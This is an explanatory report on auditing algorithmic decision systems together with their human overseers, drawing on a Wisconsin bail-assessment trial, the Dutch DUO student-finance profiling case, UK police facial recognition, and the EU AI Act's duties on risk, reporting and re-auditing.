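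The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The main analysis counted a decision as wrong if the judge required bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released without it, or released someone on a signature who then committed one.

The PSA's recommendation influenced the judge, whose decisions matched it in 70% of cases when it was withheld and 75.5% when it was provided. But the error rate did not change significantly, overall or for any group defined by race or gender. An auditor who measured only how often the judge followed the advice could have mistaken the higher agreement rate for an improvement.

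The PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge. It would have required unnecessary bail more often, and its overall error rate for non-white arrestees was significantly higher. The data clearly show that the judge did better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they didn't show the PSA doing better at any weighting of the two mistakes that the researchers tried. The researchers also ran Llama 3, now an old language model, on the same cases, and it too recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it.

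The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that 28% of the people arrested committed a new crime when the court had the assessment and 27% when it did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. But the court's decisions did change. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, it released 45% on a signature when it had the assessment and 58% when it did not.

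Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, since they estimate that it would have deterred only about 5% of those arrested. The second explanation matters to auditors who judge oversight by its final results, because if a decision barely affects what happens next, even perfect advice and oversight will appear to achieve little.

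The trial is a limited guide to other settings because it took place in one county and tested a simple scoring formula. Its definition of a correct decision also considers only what a person would do if released on a signature, not whether bail would have changed that behavior.

### Whether professionals correct a discriminatory system

The court's scores left out race and gender. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when a system openly uses such characteristics. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, half in Italy and half in Germany, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. This experiment is the basis for the EDPS's remark that professionals follow fair and unfair systems equally readily.

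The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train "fair" models, which ignored gender and nationality, and "generic" models, which used both. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

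Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to have help from a fair model, a generic model or no model. Those with a model could see how much weight it gave to each characteristic, and the researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

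| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Nationality bias remained |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model, even with a warning. The fair model removed the professionals' bias against men but not their bias based on nationality. An auditor could not have predicted these results by examining the models and the professionals separately. The generic model's preference for men outweighed the professionals' preference for women, while the fair model had no nationality preference to offset theirs.

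Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see algorithm aversion here, not automation bias. This matters to an auditor because people can ignore advice often enough to lose the benefit of its accuracy and still be influenced by its bias.

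Adding numbers doesn't represent real work well, and the models' accuracy may be overstated because the researchers had no separate test data. The findings from the follow-up interviews are easier to apply elsewhere. Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override and said that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking overrides for bias and regularly monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions, which amounts to measuring the joint decision.

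### The Dutch student-finance case, stage by stage

The case of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, shows how auditors can trace unequal treatment through a process that combines an algorithm with human selection. DUO gave more money to students who lived away from their parents and checked for false claims. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

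In June 2023, journalists reported that more than 95% of students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The accountancy firm PwC then investigated for the education minister, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit did so for DUO. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* compares the make-up of the initial student population with that of the students remaining after each step of the control process. If a group's share grows at a step, that step selected the group disproportionately.

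| Stage | Who or what selected | Finding for students with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | Algorithm | About twice as likely to be rated high-risk as students of Dutch descent |
| Choice of students to check | DUO staff | Selection by staff increased the over-representation |
| Result of the check | Inspectors and DUO | More wrongly paid grants found, mainly because DUO checked this group more |
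| Appeal | DUO's appeal procedure | Many of those appealing, but no bias found in the procedure itself |

The profile contained no data on origin, but it gave higher risk scores to vocational students and to students living near their parents. Students with a non-European background were over-represented in both groups. The "twice as likely" figure comes from Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The article also reports that students with a non-European background received more visits even when the profile rated them low-risk. The profile cannot explain that difference. PwC also found that manual selection had strengthened the bias.

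An auditor can separate the profile's contribution from the staff's by asking what would have happened if staff had treated students with the same risk rating alike. In an invented example, a profile rates 20% of one group and 10% of another as high-risk. If staff visited 30% of high-risk students and 5% of low-risk students in both groups, they would visit 10% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, a ratio of 1.3. If they actually visited 45% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk students in the first group, and kept to the original rates in the second, they would visit 17% of the first group and the ratio would be 2.3. The profile alone accounts for a ratio of 1.3, and the staff's choices account for the increase to 2.3.

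Checking one group more often also produced misleading evidence. DUO found more wrongly paid grants among students with a non-European background largely because it checked those students more often. This is the selective labels problem again, since nobody knew how many students DUO had not checked had made false claims. An agency that judged its risk profile by the number of false claims it found could easily have concluded that the profile was working.

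DUO did not record students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for more than 300,000 students. Auditors can still learn something about bias without such data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that searches for clusters of people whom an algorithm treats unfavourably. The cluster with the highest bias contained more vocational students and more people living near their parents, which fits the national statistics.

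DUO had received warnings much earlier. According to the official report, quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was known by 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. Nobody re-examined the risk profile in response. Some years later, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in the reports of the external inspectors who made the visits, and apparently did nothing about that either.

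The government apologised in 2024. That October, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. The minister reversed the penalties partly because both the automated and the manual selection had faults, and a system audit of the profile would have uncovered only those in the automated selection.

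### One audit or two

Galdon Clavell argues for a single "end-to-end" audit that follows a system from its data to its effects on people. Models that perform very well in isolation can be inefficient or harmful in their real setting, she writes, so most of the audit work should concern what happens before and after the model runs. The DUO case supports her, because the inequality in checks built up over several stages, and an auditor assigned to only one stage would have underestimated it.

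A single audit also avoids duplicate work, because the same panel can judge the applications once for every purpose. The software firm and the hiring company find it harder to blame each other when one report shows how many errors each added. A single audit also makes one auditor responsible for calculating the joint figures, which two auditors with separate contracts may each regard as the other's job.

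It is still useful to examine the system and its overseers separately, because a joint figure does not show where a fault lies. The hiring company's impact ratio is 0.68 because recruiters made a fairly balanced set of recommendations unequal, but a biased system could produce the same ratio if recruiters accepted all its recommendations. Also, if the software firm has 200 customers, one good system audit can serve many of them, while each customer's recruiters need their own test.

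The Act also splits duties between provider and deployer, and *Better Together?* gives this as one reason the Act only partly supports fairness through human oversight.

The most practical arrangement is probably for both auditors to examine the same applications and agree in advance on a joint calculation. The hiring company should be responsible for that calculation, because only it has both the recommendations and the final decisions. If the provider audited the system on other employers' applications, the company will have to repeat at least the comparison between groups on its own applications.

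Galdon Clavell acknowledges that even an end-to-end audit does not examine whether the system should exist. In June 2026, after the DUO case, a Dutch state commission advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling in their tasks and services, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. A joint measurement can inform the debate over profiling by showing whether people corrected a profile's errors or added to them, but it cannot settle whether citizens should be profiled at all.

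## Acting on the findings: repairing the system, the oversight or both

Once both auditors have reported, the hiring company has to decide what to change. The remedy depends on the combination of the two results, judged against thresholds the company set in advance.

| | Oversight sound | Oversight faulty |
|---|---|---|
| System sound | Keep both and repeat the audits when something changes | Change the caseload, staffing, training or screen; remove any review step that does more harm than good |
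| System faulty | Retrain the system or restrict its use; rely on overseers only for errors they demonstrably catch | Stop using the system, repair it, then retest the overseers on the new version |

Even with two good results, the company has to check the joint decisions, because small inequalities at each stage can multiply.

If the oversight is faulty but the system is not, the remedy depends on the cause. If recruiters oversee the system poorly because they are overloaded, for example, a course on automation bias would only take up more of their time.

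Sometimes the best repair is to remove part of the review. In the worked example, recruiters withdrew 43 invitations, 30 of them from qualified people. If the company stopped routinely reviewing invitations and recruiters handled rejections as before, accuracy would rise from 85.3% to 87% and the impact ratio from 0.68 to 0.82. The share of qualified applicants in group B who are rejected would fall from 30% to 18%. The company could not drop the review altogether, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse any recommendation. If nobody reviewed the rejections, the company would probably also be making automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

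If only the system is faulty, the provider has to correct it, for example by retraining the model on better data. The hiring company usually can't do this, but it can restrict the system's use. If most of the errors affect applicants with foreign degrees, the company could have recruiters read those applicants' CVs without seeing the system's recommendation. Good overseers can limit the harm in the meantime, but the company should set a date by which it will stop depending on them to do so.

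If both the system and its oversight are faulty, suspending the system is usually safest. The company can reduce recruiters' caseloads immediately, but should wait for the corrected system before retesting them. It also needs to know how well recruiters perform without the system. In the worked example, they were slightly less accurate without it, and they may favour group A even when they work alone.

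None of these repairs helps people the company has already turned down. In the worked example, those people include 81 qualified applicants, 60 of them in group B. Someone should reread the rejected CVs and contact the applicants who deserved an invitation, at least where the vacancy is still open.

### Who must be told

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, three articles determine who has to hear about a problem.

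| Finding | Who informs whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Experience relevant to the provider's monitoring (Articles 26(5) and 72) | Deployer informs provider | None stated |
| The system may present a risk even when used as instructed (Article 26(5)) | Deployer informs provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, and suspends use | Without undue delay |
| A serious incident that the deployer identifies (Article 26(5)) | Deployer informs provider first, then importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
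| A serious incident linked to the system (Article 73) | Provider informs the authority of the country where it happened | As soon as a link is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident |

Article 73 requires a serious incident to be reported within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if it is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a hiring company that waits a week to tell the provider may use up about half of the general 15-day limit. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26.

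Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation of the causes. The provider should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before retraining anything.

These duties concern faults and risks of the system, so they don't apply well to faulty oversight. If an accurate system recommended inviting applicants and prejudiced recruiters rejected them, this would probably not be an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", as the Act's definition requires. The company might have broken discrimination law without having to report anything under Article 73. The three articles also don't require anyone to tell the rejected applicants about the error.

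### Whether a known bias may be left to human checkers

A provider that knows its system misses more qualified people in group B might prefer to warn recruiters and leave the corrections to them. Article 9(5) permits this only for the part of the problem that the provider can't remove. It lists three kinds of measure:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
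2. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

The article implies a ranking of these measures, because the second covers only risks that remain after the first. Engineers use the same order for machinery, where a guard over the blade comes before a warning label. A recruiter's check of each recommendation belongs to the second measure, and a course for recruiters belongs to the third. The first measure is required as far as it is technically feasible, so a provider that could fix the bias cannot simply argue that checking is cheaper.

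After all these measures, the remaining risk must still be acceptable. If the provider counts on recruiters to make it so, it needs evidence that they catch the errors in question. Ordinary diligence may not be enough, as a simple formula shows. If recruiters withdraw no invitations from qualified people, then for each group:

final false negative rate = system's false negative rate × (1 − share of wrong rejections reversed)

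If recruiters reversed half of the wrong rejections in both groups, fewer people would be harmed, but qualified applicants in group B would still be twice as likely as those in group A to be wrongly rejected. To bring group B's rate from 20% to the 5% that group A would then have, recruiters would have to reverse three-quarters of group B's wrong rejections. In the worked example, they reversed only a tenth.

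### Facial recognition in British policing

The AI Act does not bind British police, but they have relied on human checks to contain a known bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes how police search for an unknown suspect. A trained operator uses an algorithm from the German company Cognitec to compare a picture, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The operator inspects the possible matches and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it and must look for other evidence.

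The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for the Home Office, which published the results on 4 December 2025. At the setting police used, the algorithm found the right person in more than 99% of searches in which that person was in the database. It was also more likely to return wrong matches for some groups in what the Home Office called "a limited set of circumstances". *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) reports that, at certain settings, the false-positive rate was 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces.

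The Home Office replied that "manual safeguards" had always been in place and reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. Its summary doesn't include how many wrong matches they catch. At the rates above, even if checkers rejected none of the false matches for white people, they would have to reject more than 99% of those for Black people to make the risks equal. That is implausible given the passport experiment by White and colleagues, in which trained staff often chose the wrong face. But the rates above may have been measured at different settings from those that police use.

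The police learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council greatly reduced it by raising the similarity score required for a match. A month later the council reversed the decision because forces complained of fewer leads, according to council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Whether this drop was a serious loss or a benefit depends on whether most of the missing matches were the right person, and someone would have had to check a sample of them to find out.

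The ICO, the data protection regulator, did not hear of the bias until late November 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then, the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It had also bought another algorithm, which testers found could run without significant differences between groups, but the old one stayed in use.

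In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away and held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on the officers' own visual assessment after the software had returned the match. The case shows that a wrong match can pass the checks, though not how often they fail. The police chiefs' documents had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, which is weak reassurance if forces do not look for them.

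In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some did not make enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Some police use went unrecorded, which would make it hard to measure how well the checks work.

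The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog a week before the inspectors reported. The data protection regulator's audits of five forces had already produced 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator also wants all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is on a watch list (ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026)).

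Essex Police handled a similar problem differently. One of two evaluations of its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, suggested a bias; the other did not. The force paused the system, worked with the supplier on the software and commissioned a further assessment before deciding to resume, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. This response follows the order in Article 9(5) more closely, although published error rates would be better evidence than the force's confidence in the result.

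### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, predicted this kind of problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, Green argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests otherwise. The promise of a human check then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. When harm follows, officials and suppliers can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to prevent it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's warning that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". They use "humanwashing" to mean offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without evidence of what the human achieves.

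Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using it at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the body could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The legal study *Better Together?* accepts that overseers may fail but still considers the extra safeguard of human oversight preferable from a regulator's point of view. The study values the accountability that oversight provides, but this accountability worries Green because the person who is easiest to identify may have had the least power over the system's design.

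Johann Laux, who also co-wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, offers a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review their decisions because they do not assume that officials are wise and honest. Laux would design AI oversight with the same distrust and proposes six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, legal accountability and transparency. The hiring company would expect individual overseers to fail and arrange for others to notice. Recruiters might serve as overseers for a fixed term, record reasons that applicants can challenge, and have a colleague independently review some of their decisions.

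Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The Wisconsin judge probably did better than the risk score alone, and child-protection staff reduced the disparities their algorithm would have produced. But the Joint Research Centre's professionals did not prevent discrimination even after a warning, so nobody should assume that oversight works until they have tested it. The British case supports the point about legitimacy, since a biased algorithm stayed in use while officials cited checks that nobody had measured. It only partly supports the point about blame. The force attributed the arrest to its officers' judgement, although the Home Office had told Parliament that it was "the provider of the system" (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)). But Choudhury's damages claim is against the force, not the officers (Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial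 recognition software*).

Laux's principles come from political theory, and the article does not test them together. Some could backfire, for instance if short terms leave overseers with too little practice. The principles are also compatible with Green's main demand, because a company can require evidence before it introduces a system and still plan for its overseers to fail afterwards. A public vote would make little sense for a private employer, but it would be reasonable to test recruiters with planted errors before launch.

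### When to repeat each audit

Neither the Act nor any finished standard sets a timetable for repeating both audits. These are reasonable rules of thumb:

| What has changed | System audit | Oversight audit |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat performance, group and robustness tests | Retest with the kinds of error the new version makes |
| Different applicants or jobs | Repeat performance and group tests on recent cases | Retest if the system now makes different errors |
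| Staff turnover | No repeat needed | Test new overseers; repeat in full once about a third of the team is new |
| New interface | Check that the recommendations are unchanged | Repeat the tests of error detection |
| Override rate rises or falls | Re-examine a sample of recommendations | Re-review a sample of overrides and acceptances |
| Nothing known | Repeat yearly | Repeat yearly |

The company needs to distinguish real changes in the override rate from chance variation. In the worked example, recruiters overrode 91 of 1,000 recommendations, or 9.1%. With 1,000 applications a month, chance alone would rarely take the rate outside 6.4% to 11.8%, which is three standard errors either side of 9.1%. A fall below that range could mean that the system has improved or that recruiters have stopped reading, and the company can find out which only through a re-review.

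A model update can make an oversight result invalid even if the same people work under the same conditions. Suppose, in a new example, that the old version makes 120 errors in 1,000 applications. Eighty are obvious, such as misread job titles, and 40 are subtle. Recruiters catch 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and mistakenly override 5% of right recommendations. The update removes 60 of the obvious errors:

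| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 80 obvious, 40 subtle | 20 obvious, 40 subtle |
| Errors caught | 56 + 4 = 60 (50%) | 14 + 4 = 18 (30%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 44 | 47 |
| Accuracy of system alone | 88% | 94% |
| Accuracy after review | 89.6% | 91.1% |

The recruiters are as skilled as before, but their hit rate falls from 50% to 30%. Their review used to raise accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and now lowers it by 2.9. In practice, the effect could be worse, because recruiters may keep looking for weaknesses that the provider has fixed, or check less carefully when they find fewer errors.

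The law requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so a planned update needs no new assessment. After any update, the hiring company can run its old test applications through both versions, read the cases in which the recommendation changed, and base the next set of planted errors on the new version's mistakes.

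### Decisions too fast or too numerous to review

Some systems act too fast for a person to review each case. Suppose a bank's system screens 40,000 card payments an hour and blocks suspicious ones within a second. If each review took two minutes, the bank would need 1,333 people working at once, and customers would have to wait at the till. The Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk credit-scoring category, but the same problem arises with some high-risk systems, such as those that help run electricity networks. *Better Together?* notes that oversight by other technology is preferable where the scale is far beyond human capacity. An auditor would then test the monitoring software as a system and the people who receive its warnings as overseers.

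With no individual review to examine, the oversight audit turns to sampling, alerts and the power to stop the system.

Staff should check a random sample that includes payments the system allowed, because missed fraud can't appear among blocked payments. If they find no errors in n random cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 only rules out error rates above about 1%, which at this volume could still mean 400 wrong decisions an hour. The auditor should ask whether the sample is large enough given the harm errors could cause, and whether it includes enough cases from small groups.

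Alerts can fail by staying silent or by sounding too often. If software compares 20 customer groups every hour and uses the conventional threshold of z = 1.96, chance alone will produce about 24 alerts a day, and staff will learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold to 3 would reduce this to about one a day, but small problems would take longer to detect. To test the alerts and the staff together, the auditor can feed a simulated fault, such as a doubling of blocked payments for one group, into a copy of the monitoring system and record how long a person takes to notice and understand the problem.

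The power to stop needs a drill too, ideally at night or on a weekend, when the person with the authority may be asleep. The damage depends mainly on the delay:

extra wrong decisions = decisions per hour × increase in error rate × hours until the system stops

If a fault adds two percentage points to the bank's error rate and staff need three hours to detect it and stop the system, the system makes 2,400 extra wrong decisions, compared with 400 if they need half an hour. The bank also needs a safe alternative, such as simpler rules that block only very large payments. Customers should have a quick way to contest a block, but their complaints cannot replace the random sample, because many people with a blocked card will pay another way instead of complaining.
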